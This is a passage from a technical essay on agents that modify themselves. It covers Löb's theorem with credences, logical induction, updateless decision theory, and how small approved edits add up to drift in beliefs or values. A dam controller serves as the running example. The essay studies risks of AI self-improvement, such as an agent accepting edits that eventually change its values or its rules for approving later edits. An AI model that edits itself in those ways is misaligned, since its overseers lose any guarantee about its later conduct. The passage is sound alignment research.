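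### Löb's theorem with credences

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem still holds if "φ has a proof" becomes "the agent's credence in φ is at least 0.9". It doesn't, and the false equation 0 = 1 is a counterexample.

Suppose an agent can prove that 0 ≠ 1 and can also prove facts about its own credences. It can then prove that its credence in "0 ≠ 1" is above 0.9. Its credences in a claim and in the claim's negation add up to 1, and the agent can prove this too, so it can prove that its credence in "0 = 1" is below 0.1. The agent has now refuted the statement "my credence in '0 = 1' is at least 0.9". Since a false statement implies anything, it can prove

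if my credence in "0 = 1" is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1.

If Löb's theorem held for credences, the agent would also have to prove that 0 = 1, but nothing forces it to. Because probabilities add up to 1, the agent can conclude from its high credence in 0 ≠ 1 that it doesn't have high credence in 0 = 1. A theory that works only with proofs can't conclude from its proof of 0 ≠ 1 that it has no proof of 0 = 1, because that would establish its own consistency.

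Löb's own argument also fails for credences, because one of its steps holds only approximately. A theory that proves a sentence can also prove that the sentence is provable, but an agent whose credence in a sentence is at least 0.9 can be certain only that this credence is above 0.89, or any other number below 0.9. Let L be equivalent to "if my credence in L is at least 0.9, then φ". Löb's steps now lead to "if my credence in L is at least 0.91, then φ". The 0.91 can be brought as close to 0.9 as one likes but can't equal it, so the result stays slightly weaker than L and the argument stops.

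By Löb's theorem, two programs will both cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will. In much the same way, a line of successors can all continue if each first looks for a proof that continuing is worthwhile. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that agents that use credences lose the theorem and so can't simply take over this kind of agreement. The post looks for a replacement in the Payor Lemma, a related result that supports a similar agreement without Löb's theorem.

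Trust also requires more than the absence of an obstacle. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent would keep its properties. His counterexample also assumes that an agent can have consistent credences about its own credences, which is not obvious.

### A credence function that describes itself approximately

Let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below 0.3". Suppose the agent always knows its own credences exactly. If its credence in G is below 0.3, it knows that G is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 0.3 or more, it knows that G is false, so its credence should be 0. So no credence in G is consistent with what the agent knows.

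Paul Christiano and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, proposed a solution in 2013. They required the agent to know its credences only approximately. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The agent can now have a credence of exactly 0.3 in G. It is certain that this credence lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it doesn't know whether the credence is below 0.3. It considers that 30 per cent likely, which is the right credence for G. Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that an agent can have credences like this in every sentence of its language at once. For a similar reason, an accurate self-prediction exists when the edited self responds continuously to the prediction.

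The agent's knowledge of its own credences can become more precise but never exact. If A is a contradiction, the agent can establish that its credence in A is below 0.1, below 0.01, and below any other particular positive number. But it can't combine these results to conclude that its credence is below every positive number, because it would then know that its credence is exactly zero, and exact knowledge would bring back the paradox.

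The agent gains a consistent way to reason about its own probabilities. But the proof shows only that suitable credences exist, not how to compute them. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an online post about the result, the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until someone had a computable version and had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

An agent can also know its credences precisely and still be wrong to rely on them. The dam controller could know to many decimal places that its credence in a flood is 0.9, even though floods come on one night in ten. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents that trust their future selves without a reason can fall into the procrastination paradox.

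### Credences as market prices

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, provides one kind of reason. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes the method. It assigns credences to mathematical claims, including claims about what a program will output, before anyone has proved or computed the answer.

The method treats a credence as a price. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.3. Every day, a theorem prover publishes a few more theorems. Simple programs called *traders* then submit orders that specify how many shares each would buy or sell at any given prices. The algorithm looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders would gain at most a tiny amount, no matter which claims are true.

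Such prices always exist because orders must change continuously with prices. Without this requirement, a trader could buy shares in G at any price below 30 cents and sell them at any price above, and the algorithm might find no price that worked. The fixed-point method is the same one Christiano and colleagues used, but here the algorithm can compute prices that are close enough.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible winnings don't, counting every way of valuing its shares that is compatible with the theorems published so far. A trader is efficient if its daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. An algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives each possible trader a starting budget, with the budgets adding up to a finite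 sum, and chooses prices that prevent the whole group from winning without limit. This also prevents any one trader from doing so, because if one trader could win without limit, so could the group.

For example, suppose the dam controller has a river simulation that takes a week to run on each of an endless list of artificial storms. One storm in ten makes the simulated dam overflow, and no fast program can tell which. If the controller kept pricing an overflow at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share for every storm at that price and pay out $1 on a tenth of them, for an average profit of 10 cents per share. A logical inductor can't keep losing money this way forever, so its price has to approach 10 cents.

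No bounded agent can be safe from every Dutch book, so logical induction requires only that nobody can Dutch-book the agent easily. Demski and colleagues explain that ease here depends on how long a description the betting strategy needs and how much computation it takes.

### Trusting one's later prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a self-trust theorem for every logical inductor. Let φ be a claim, p a number between 0 and 1, and B the claim "on a certain later day, my credence in φ will be above p". If Pₙ is the inductor's credence on day n, then

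Pₙ(φ and B) ≳ p × Pₙ(B)

The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall on the left side shrinks to zero as n grows. The exact theorem also softens the threshold, so a later credence very close to p counts only partially. Dividing both sides by Pₙ(B) shows that, conditional on its later credence in φ being above p, the inductor's present credence in φ is roughly at least p.

A trading argument shows why this holds. Suppose the controller assigns probability 0.5 to its credence in an overflow from a certain storm being above 0.8 next month, and probability 0.3 to both this happening and the storm causing an overflow. Given that its later credence will be above 0.8, its current credence in an overflow is only 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so it distrusts its later self.

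A trader can profit from this distrust. It sells 0.8 of a share in "the later credence will be above 0.8" for 40 cents and buys one share in the combined claim for 30 cents, which leaves it with 10 cents. If next month's credence is 0.8 or lower, neither claim pays and the trader keeps its 10 cents. If it is above 0.8, the trader owes 80 cents, but its share in the combined claim is now worth as much as a share in the overflow, which it can sell for more than 80 cents. A controller that repeatedly made this mistake by the same margin would lose without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making it.

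The theorem has the same "at least" form as total trust, and a companion theorem extends it, again approximately, to quantities with a known range. A program can therefore approach total trust by following a definite procedure, without foreseeing what it will believe.

In the rewritten version of the theorem, a small shortfall on the left-hand side can leave the inductor's conditional credence much too low when B is unlikely. A shortfall of 0.001 makes that credence too low by 0.002 if Pₙ(B) is 0.5, but by 0.5 if Pₙ(B) is 0.002. An inductor that is nearly certain it won't change its mind may therefore give very little weight to what it would think if it did.

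### Limits of the self-trust theorem

The theorem concerns the long run and gives no error bound for any particular day. An inductor's early credences can be almost anything. If the first million days of prices were replaced with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could win only a finite amount on those days and could exploit the altered market later only if some efficient trader could exploit the original one. The dam controller needs a forecast of tonight's flood, and the theorem allows that forecast to be very bad.

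The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The traders are fast, but the algorithm has to consider more and more of them and search for prices that defeat them all. An agent that used a quick approximation could not assume that the theorem still applied.

For belief edits, the most important limit on this self-trust is that it covers only later credences that come from the same algorithm running for longer. However much a logical inductor's credences change, it is learning, not editing itself. Its self-trust justifies decisions such as spending another minute on a chess move, but does not by itself justify an edit that replaces its inference machinery. In the trading argument, the trader sells its share at next month's price, which it can do only if the same market is still setting prices. If the controller's later credences came from a new routine, a high credence from that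 routine would not oblige anyone in the old market to pay 80 cents for the share.

An inductor can also come to rely on another forecaster without installing it. If the forecaster is fast and keeps giving better probabilities than the market, a trader that copies it will make money until the prices reflect its forecasts. This requires the forecaster to have a long record on similar questions, which a newly written routine doesn't have.

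### Trust as having no wish to modify

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, defines self-trust in terms of decisions. An agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it would not prefer to modify that other self when given the chance. This trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications. In the paper's model, a modification forces a particular response to a particular observation, so trust means that the agent doesn't expect to gain by replacing its later choice with a fixed one. Total trust guarantees much the same thing.

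The paper's theorems concern *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent responds to an observation the way it would have wanted to commit to responding beforehand. A thought experiment shows why this matters for self-modification. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

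Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45. After the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this by Bayes's rule expects that paying would only lose it $10, so it refuses. If it could have edited itself before the toss, it would have made itself an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing the edit, because it judges every response using its starting credences. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply here, since Omega's payment depends on how the agent would react to the evidence.

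Dai devised two versions of the theory. Demski and colleagues' first theorem is about UDT 1.1, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. In UDT 1.0, the agent calculates each response separately when it needs it, and is unsure what its other calculations will produce.

That uncertainty can keep UDT 1.0 from coordinating with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If q is its credence that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is above two thirds, even though pressing green twice would earn more. The agent would have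 a reason to edit itself into UDT 1.1.

The second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each response in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. If this holds and only outward behaviour matters, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result too, because the agent's self-trust comes mostly from the assumption that it regards its decisions as good, rather than from how it makes them.

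### Trusting a calculation before running it

Their third theorem lets the agent reason about a decision it has not yet made. Suppose the dam controller has received tonight's reading, and one of its available actions is to rewrite its response to an upstream alarm so that it always opens the gates. The theorem rules out a strict preference for this edit in five steps, and every step except the second needs an assumption.

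1. The edit changes only the response to the alarm and can't set off further edits (*Limited Self-Modification*). It is worth as much as behaving in the same way tonight without editing, supposing that the alarm was going to open the gates anyway (*Fine-Grained Fairness*).
2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of an action tonight and a response to the alarm.
3. The controller expects to do at least as well if its response to the alarm is whatever a search for the best combination would select (*Faith in Joint Argmax*; the "argmax" of a calculation is the option that scores highest).
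4. It is certain that this search would select the same response to the alarm as a search that considered the alarm alone (*Action Coordination*).
5. It is certain that it will in fact respond to the alarm by carrying out the second search, though it needn't know the result (*Knowledge of Decision Procedure*).

The last supposition therefore gives the controller no new information, so the edit is worth no more than the best action the controller could take tonight without editing itself. Unlike the first theorem, this one meets the requirements of Vingean reflection.

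Demski and colleagues think it only just does so. At the third step, the controller must expect its unfinished search to be worth at least as much as the option the search will eventually find. Suppose the best combination is worth −0.4, but the controller expects only −0.6 before it finishes searching. The assumption then fails, and the theorem no longer rules out a preference for the edit. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

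The controller also satisfies the assumption if it overestimates the search and expects −0.1. An agent that overestimates the quality of its later decisions may therefore see no reason to modify them. The theorem explains why such an agent doesn't modify itself, but it doesn't show that this is the right choice.

The restriction to one changed response is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed a good deal, but not completely for an agent that learns from experience. If an edit permanently changes infinitely many responses, as replacing the inference machinery does, the agent won't have seen all of the consequences at any finite time, so it can't learn how good the edit was.

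The proof also places one expectation inside another, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano and colleagues' framework could supply them, but it isn't computationally feasible. Logical induction has properties that help with such reasoning, but it is poorly suited to updateless decisions because an updateless agent relies on its starting credences, which in a logical inductor are close to arbitrary.

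To suggest a way out, Demski and colleagues change the story about Omega. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses. The agent should then learn from them and pay if its credence in heads, h, is below 10/11, the point at which 10h = 100(1 − h). In another version, Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues propose that an agent treat the results of its own further thinking like the tosses in the first version whenever that is to its advantage, so that poor starting credences do less damage. They have not found conditions that guarantee this.

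### Weakening the assumptions

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online manuscript that builds on the third theorem, allows the agent to misjudge its unfinished search. If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε and the other assumptions hold, the agent expects to gain at most ε from an edit. In the example above, the controller would expect to gain at most 0.2 from rewriting its response. This bound is easy to check because the error enters at one step and the remaining steps don't enlarge it.

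The manuscript also argues that the average error tends to zero for an agent that learns from repeated decisions, though this takes longer proofs and more assumptions. One approach requires the agent to try every combination of responses infinitely often, but less and less frequently. By Fine-Grained Fairness, trying a combination reveals the value of an edit that would force it, so the agent can learn about the edit without making it. However, the average error can tend to zero even if the agent never stops making large errors. For example, an agent that misjudged a decision by 1 on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would still satisfy the condition. The results also assume that the agent and its successor share one set of credences, and the case of a successor with its own credences remains open.

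Demski's *Communication & Trust*, a manuscript from September 2025, relaxes the earlier paper's assumption that self-modifying actions form a separate class whose effects the agent knows for certain. Instead, the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to a real machine's situation. If the dam controller opens the gates and the water floods the cabinet that houses its computer, it has changed its later reasoning through an action that was not classed as self-modifying.

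### Agents that have a reason to edit

All of these theorems describe agents that have no reason to change. UDT 1.0 has no strict preference for an edit if it already makes the choices it would have wanted to force. A logical inductor needs no better forecasting routine in the long run, because no efficient trader can go on profiting from its mistakes. A bounded agent often does have a reason to change, such as saving time, which is why the orchard program deletes hypotheses. The models leave this reason out, because in them each search for the best option always returns its result and the time it takes has no effect on the value of a policy.

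The results can still help such an agent find out what is wrong. If the dam controller wants to rewrite its response to the alarm, at least one assumption of the third theorem must fail. The controller may doubt that its later search will do as well as a fixed rule, or it may expect its separate decisions to clash. These faults need different repairs. A fixed rule for the alarm would not improve a poor search, which also governs every other response.

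The theorems don't show whether a proposed repair is an improvement. Suppose the controller now uses a crude rule and considers replacing it with a logical inductor. The self-trust theorem describes how the inductor's credences will eventually relate to its own later ones. To approve the replacement, the controller needs some reason, from its present credences, to expect better forecasts during the years the dam will stand.

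MATS, a research-mentoring programme, reports in its profile *Abram Demski* that he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now studies trust between agents that learn in the ordinary way. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and the problem is to find when the first should trust the second. *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post, also uses logical induction to represent these two kinds of progress, and presents it as a partial model of when repeated self-improvement goes well or badly. An agent that gives itself new inference machinery faces a similar problem, because its edited self is a second learner with its own early errors and rate of improvement. The agent has to decide whether to trust that learner before either has reached the long run in which the theorems hold.

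## How many small approved edits add up to a large change

An agent that keeps editing itself can end up with beliefs it would once have refused, even though it approved every edit under a sensible rule. This drift can come from rare errors, small losses the agent knowingly tolerates, or losses too far in the future to affect the decision.

### Rare errors

Suppose the dam controller makes 1,000 edits, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being bad. The probability that all of them are good is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one bad edit, even though the controller was justified in being 99.9 per cent sure of each one.

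The figure of 63 per cent depends on the errors being independent. If the only danger is a flaw in the controller's reasoning that would spoil every edit, and the probability of that flaw is 0.1 per cent, the risk after 1,000 edits is still 0.1 per cent. If no two errors can occur together, the risks add up to 100 per cent, and one bad edit is certain.

A shared flaw may also show up in the record of past edits. If the controller starts with a credence of 0.5 that it has a flaw that spoils one edit in ten, fifty good edits lower that credence to about 0.005. But if the flaw would spoil only one edit in 100,000, a thousand good edits lower the credence only to 0.4975. The controller also has to be able to tell good edits from bad ones, which may take years if an edit concerns rare floods.

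The total risk can stay small over an endless series of edits if the risk of each edit falls fast enough. If the first edit has a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 0.2 per cent. An agent whose reasoning improves might achieve this for a while, but each halving requires a check that is twice as reliable.

Some bad edits can be undone. If the controller has a 5 per cent chance, at every later edit, of noticing a fault and removing it, it will be faulty only about 2 per cent of the time in the long run. Interviewed in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein thought that a self-improving program could rely on methods that only tend to work when it edits its image processing, because it can recover from a mistake there, but not when it edits the code that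 checks its future rewrites. A fault in that code can let in further faults. Deleting a true hypothesis is also hard to reverse.

### A billion self-modifications

Fallenstein was concerned with programs that rewrite themselves billions of times. If the risk per rewrite is below one in 100 billion, a program has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting through a billion rewrites safely, because the risks add up to less than 1 per cent.

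*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the online post that introduced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, says the aim of studying proof was to avoid a significant new and independent risk with every edit, not to achieve absolute safety. If an agent relies on proofs from the same axioms for a billion edits, it takes the risk of false axioms once instead of a billion times.

However good the proof about a program is, the hardware can still fail, for example if a cosmic ray flips a switch in a chip. Fallenstein proposed proving how the program would behave on an ideal computer, then using error correction to make it very probable that a real computer behaves the same way. The post makes the related point that a program's early edits take place inside a chip, where events are far more predictable than outside.

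Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly, because the computations become intractable and people need many hours to write an exact specification of a complicated system. Fallenstein expected this to be less of a problem for later programs, because they could carry out long chains of tedious steps without fatigue and their designers could give them a way of representing code that translates easily into proofs. She did not demonstrate this, and no such programs existed at the time. She also expected them to use logic to reason about their own components but not about objects such as chairs. Proof would therefore protect the way an agent computes its credences, but its beliefs about the world would be left to other methods.

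Testing seems unable to provide the same confidence. Even with ideal trials, an agent would need about 300 billion without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100 billion. According to the post, average performance on a set of test problems is unsuitable for judging edits that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that interprets the agent's goals. Fallenstein added that no trial could reproduce the relevant conditions, because an early rewrite has to work after the program has become far more capable, and the program can't simulate that without the resources it will have then.

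Jacob Steinhardt, the graduate student who had proposed attaching a safety proof to every modification, thought statistics might provide a long-lasting guarantee without logic. He suggested using a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A strict limit applies to the whole sequence even though the individual steps can be quite uncertain.

If credences satisfy Reflection, the chance of a large rise has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of edits. Suppose the dam controller has a credence of 0.1 that a certain spillway will fail, and each later self's credence equals, on average, that of the self before it. To find a limit on the chance that any later self will reach a credence of 0.5, treat the credences as prices. Someone buys a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the spillway fails, and plans to sell it as soon as the price reaches 50 cents.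 Since every price is fair, this plan can't bring in more than 10 cents on average. It brings in at least 50 cents whenever the price gets that high, so the chance of that is at most one in five, whether there are ten edits or a billion.

To apply the idea to safety, one can score the agent from 0 to 1, where 0 means permanent ruin. If an agent starts at 0.99 and accepts only edits that don't lower its expected score, its expected score stays at 0.99 or above. Since no score can exceed 1, the agent has at least a 99 per cent chance of never being ruined.

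Fallenstein worked through this version in an online discussion and found that it mostly restated the goal. It does not specify what the score should measure or how an agent could know that an edit keeps the score up. Steinhardt replied that the restatement was useful because it suggests rules for action. For example, an agent might take a risk only if it expected to learn something that would reduce its later risks by at least as much.

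In the interview, Fallenstein granted that martingales allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but maintained that most steps would still need extremely high confidence. The arithmetic supports her. An agent with a score of 0.99 has only 0.01 left to gain, so it can't keep balancing new risks with new improvements. Over a billion edits, the total chance of ruin still can't exceed 1 per cent, though a martingale lets the agent spread that risk unevenly.

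The two also disagreed about whether ordinary reasoning could be reliable enough. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer copy of his brain that tries to become far more intelligent without changing its values. The copy considers billions of mostly small changes and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe. She expected the copy to stop working or end up with very different values, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and declined to make most of them. The only way she knew for a person to reach that confidence was to prove theorems and have a computer check the proofs.

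Steinhardt's position was less direct. When Fallenstein put it to him, he agreed, with some qualifications, that even if human reasoning is too unreliable for this, its existence makes it likely that some similar kind of reasoning is safe enough and avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely. She also doubted that researchers would come across such a method without looking for it.

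Human experience is weak evidence about what happens when an agent replaces its inference machinery, and nobody has any experience of doing that a billion times. People change their minds all the time without obvious disaster, which may seem to favour Steinhardt, but Fallenstein answered that these changes leave the design of the brain alone. They are small compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and a self-improving program would probably make larger changes than that. Muehlhauser gave the example of his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism. It greatly changed how he handled evidence and argument, but his brain went on using the same basic learning algorithm, so even this dramatic edit to his beliefs left most of his inference machinery in place.

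A billion may also be the wrong number of edits to assume. Another participant in the 2013 discussions asked why a program would need so many when people do without them. An agent that edited itself once a second would take about 32 years to make a billion edits. If the dam controller expects to make only a thousand, a risk of one in 100,000 per edit gives it the same 99 per cent chance of avoiding a bad one. That limit is still demanding, but it is a million times less strict than one in 100 billion.

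### Tolerated losses

Drift can happen without any mistakes. The dam controller's new routine starts with a reliability of 0.90, and obeying it is better than opening the gates every night as long as its reliability stays above about 0.68. Suppose the controller accepts any update that lowers reliability by at most one percentage point, perhaps because updates make the routine easier to maintain. Each one-point drop lowers expected utility by 0.028, which is easy to overlook. After 22 such updates, the reliability is 0.68 and obeying the routine is worth −0.996, still slightly better than the −1 from opening the gates every night. The 23rd update lowers the reliability to 0.67 and the value to about −1.02. The controller would now do better to ignore the routine, although it never accepted a loss of more than one point in any update.

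The controller may not notice the loss. If it compared two versions using separate records of their reports, it would need roughly 7,500 nights with each, or about twenty years, to distinguish a reliability of 0.90 from 0.89 with reasonable confidence. A rule that accepts every update unless the records show it to be worse would therefore accept a long run of slightly worse updates.

Small changes add up like this only if most of them go in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to add or remove a point, the typical change after 23 updates would be about five points either way. But the direction is often not random, because an update that saves computing time or storage usually does so by dropping something, as when the orchard program prunes its hypotheses.

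It also matters whether the agent gets something in return. Suppose every update saves labour worth 0.03 but loses 0.028 through worse decisions. Then 23 updates bring a net gain, and the original controller would have approved the whole series if it had foreseen it. As long as the agent measures every gain and loss by the same fixed utilities and counts them correctly, a series of improvements can't add up to a loss. A series can add up to a loss when the agent accepts updates that are "not much worse" instead of requiring them to be "better", and compares each version only with the one before it.

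Medical researchers call this problem *bio-creep*. A new drug may be cheaper or have milder side effects than the standard one, so regulators may approve it if a trial shows that it is at most a set margin less effective. The new drug can then become the standard for the next trial. If the first drug cures 70 per cent of patients, 50 per cent would recover with a placebo, and the margin is five points, then in the worst case the fourth replacement is no better than the placebo, even though each replacement passed a sound trial against the drug before it.

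Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied the same effect in machine-learning software used as a medical device, whose makers may want to update it repeatedly as new data come in. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the rate of bad approvals. Policies that controlled this rate limited the decline and still approved most of the useful changes. They do this by setting a single limit on errors for the whole series of updates. A simpler precaution is to keep the original version and compare every update with it. The dam controller would then refuse the second one-point loss, since it would bring the total to two.

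Language models can lose old knowledge through edits that each looked worthwhile. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described SEAL, a method in which a language model reads a passage, writes its own study material about it, and then has its weights adjusted by training on that material. They rewarded the model for material that helped it answer questions about the passage afterwards, but did not penalize it for forgetting what it had learned before. When they applied these edits for one passage after another, the model's accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

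### Deferred losses

An agent that gives less weight to later outcomes can accept an edit that causes harm far in the future. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* shows how large that harm can become.

The agent in the paper earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and discounts future rewards by a factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 90 per cent of its value and a reward two steps ahead for 81 per cent. Its total discounted reward from any point onwards is therefore at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The agent can change its policy at every step. It is an *ε-optimiser*, meaning that the expected value of its choice falls short of the best available by at most ε.

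The limit on its losses follows in three steps:

1. Let δ be the expected value that the agent's policy at step t loses from then on, counted without any discount for the steps that have already passed.
2. Seen from step 1, that loss is t − 1 steps away, so it counts as γᵗ⁻¹ × δ. The agent's first choice can fall short by at most ε, so γᵗ⁻¹ × δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹.
3. The agent also can't lose more than everything, which is 1/(1 − γ).

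The worst-case loss at step t is therefore the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ). This is the upper bound in Theorem 7 of the paper. The theorem adds that an agent can come within a factor of γ of the bound, so it is not far too pessimistic. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it gives these values:

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 and later | 10 (everything) |

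The growth comes from discounting at every step. The agent weighs a loss of 0.01 at step 1 the same as a loss of 0.0111 that begins at step 2, or one of 0.0123 that begins at step 3. Each step of delay permits a loss 11 per cent larger, so after 22 steps the permitted loss is about ten times the original.

For example, the agent could adopt a policy that acts perfectly for 66 steps and earns nothing from then on. At step 1, the lost rewards count for 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, so an ε-optimiser may choose this policy. At step 67, the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. An agent that didn't modify itself, and whose choices were within 0.01 of the best in every situation, would still be within 0.01 of the best at step 67. The self-modifying agent lost this guarantee when it handed its later choices to a new policy.

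The bound limits the average loss over everything the agent might observe, but the loss in a particular case can be much larger. Suppose one sensor reading has a probability of 0.001, and a new policy would earn nothing after that reading. With γ = 0.9, the loss from step 2 onwards would be 10, which is discounted to 9 at step 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, so the agent may adopt the policy at once. If the reading then comes up on the first night, the agent earns nothing from the second night onwards.

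Whether this is bad depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care so little about step 67, they have lost less than 0.01 by their own measure. But if they added the discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, they care about step 67 as much as about step 1, and the agent has treated a limit on its planning as a preference. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the same ε of 0.01 permits a total loss only after about 900 steps.

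These are worst cases, and the paper does not predict that real agents will do so badly. It assumes a fixed limit on the size of each error and suggests that an agent with random errors might behave quite differently. It also leaves open whether an agent would modify itself less if it knew how unreliable it was. In this model, knowing that wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

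Slightly wrong beliefs have a different effect from slightly poor choices. The paper also considers an agent that always chooses perfectly by its own beliefs, while the probability it assigns to what it will observe next can be wrong by up to ε. Its loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 1.65 at every step. The imperfect optimiser can lose at most 0.01 at first, but from step 50 onwards its possible loss exceeds this limit.

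The perfect optimiser doesn't get worse over time, because every policy it adopts is exactly optimal by its beliefs, and those beliefs change only through learning. It therefore has no small shortfall to push into the future. Its later policies may be poor when judged by the correct beliefs, but only as poor as the original error in its beliefs allows.

This result doesn't cover an agent that edits its beliefs, because the model doesn't allow such edits. It assumes that one set of beliefs stays within 0.01 of the correct one. If the agent could also accept edits that each moved its probabilities by up to 0.01, these could add to the starting error and bring the total to 0.12 after eleven edits. Putting ε = 0.12 into the formula gives more than 10, so the formula no longer rules out losing everything. Perfect optimisation wouldn't correct the error, since the agent would still act on the beliefs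 it had drifted into.

### How trust passes along a chain of edits

Total trust is one way to judge a series of edits to beliefs. To totally trust its edited self, an agent must expect that self's decisions to do at least as well as any fixed choice. If an agent totally trusts its next self, and that self totally trusts the one after, the agent might seem entitled to trust them both. The derivation below is original and uses only Dorst and colleagues' definition for a single act of deference.

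The present agent is self 0 and its successors are self 1, self 2 and so on, with expectations E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. Let X be any payoff between 0 and 1, and let t be a sure payment in the same range. If self 2 chooses between them, the result Z is X when E₂(X) is at least t, and t otherwise.

1. Self 1 totally trusts self 2. In the cases where self 2 picks X, self 1 therefore expects X to be worth at least t. In the other cases Z is exactly t. So E₁(Z) ≥ t.
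2. Self 0 is certain that self 1 totally trusts self 2, so it is certain that E₁(Z) ≥ t.
3. Self 0 totally trusts self 1. On learning that E₁(Z) ≥ t, it would expect Z to be worth at least t. It already knows this, so E₀(Z) ≥ t now.
4. Z differs from t only when self 2 picks X. So self 0 expects X to be worth at least t in those cases, which is what total trust in self 2 requires.

Self 0 totally trusts self 2, so by the same argument, if it is certain that self 2 totally trusts self 3, it totally trusts self 3 as well. Repeating this argument shows that self 0 totally trusts the last self in a chain of any length, provided self 0 is certain that every self in the chain totally trusts the next.

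Real agents will usually have to settle for a weaker form of trust. Say that one self trusts another *with shortfall δ* if it expects Z to be worth at least t − δ, for every choice of X and t. If self 1 trusts self 2 with shortfall δ₂, step 1 gives only E₁(Z) ≥ t − δ₂. If self 0 trusts self 1 with shortfall δ₁, step 3 then gives E₀(Z) ≥ t − δ₂ − δ₁. The shortfalls add up, so a shortfall of 0.001 at every edit can total 0.1 after a hundred edits.

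The total shortfall can be as large as the sum of the shortfalls from each edit. Suppose every edit raises the dam controller's credence in a flood by 0.01, whatever the weather. Each self trusts the next with a shortfall of 0.01, and might approve the edit if it tolerated shortfalls of that size. Evacuating the town costs 12 and avoids a loss of 20 if there is a flood, so the controller evacuates once its credence is above 0.6. Starting from 0.1, it passes that point at the 51st edit and then evacuates every night. Judged by its original credence, evacuating costs 12 a night, while not evacuating has an expected loss of only 2.

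A shortfall that is small overall can be large in unlikely cases, as with a logical inductor's trust in its later credences. If the last self has only a 20 per cent chance of rating X at 0.8 or more, a total shortfall of 0.1 means the present agent's expectation of X in those cases could be as low as 0.3.

Uncertainty about the chain can also add to the shortfall. If self 0 thinks there is a probability q that self 1 doesn't totally trust self 2, then step 2 can fail with probability q. Since the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this lowers the expected value of Z by at most q. The shortfall over the whole chain is therefore at most the sum of the individual shortfalls plus the sum of these doubts, so any limit on it has to cover both rare errors and tolerated losses. A thousand edits, each with a shortfall of 0.0001 and a doubt of 0.0001, could produce a total shortfall of 0.2.

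The exact result requires certainty, which is hard to obtain for distant selves because the present agent can't foresee their beliefs or the edits they will consider. It could get that certainty from a rule that every self obeys, such as accepting only edits whose results it totally trusts. But then the present agent needs to know that no later self will edit the rule.

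## Edits that change the standard by which later edits are judged

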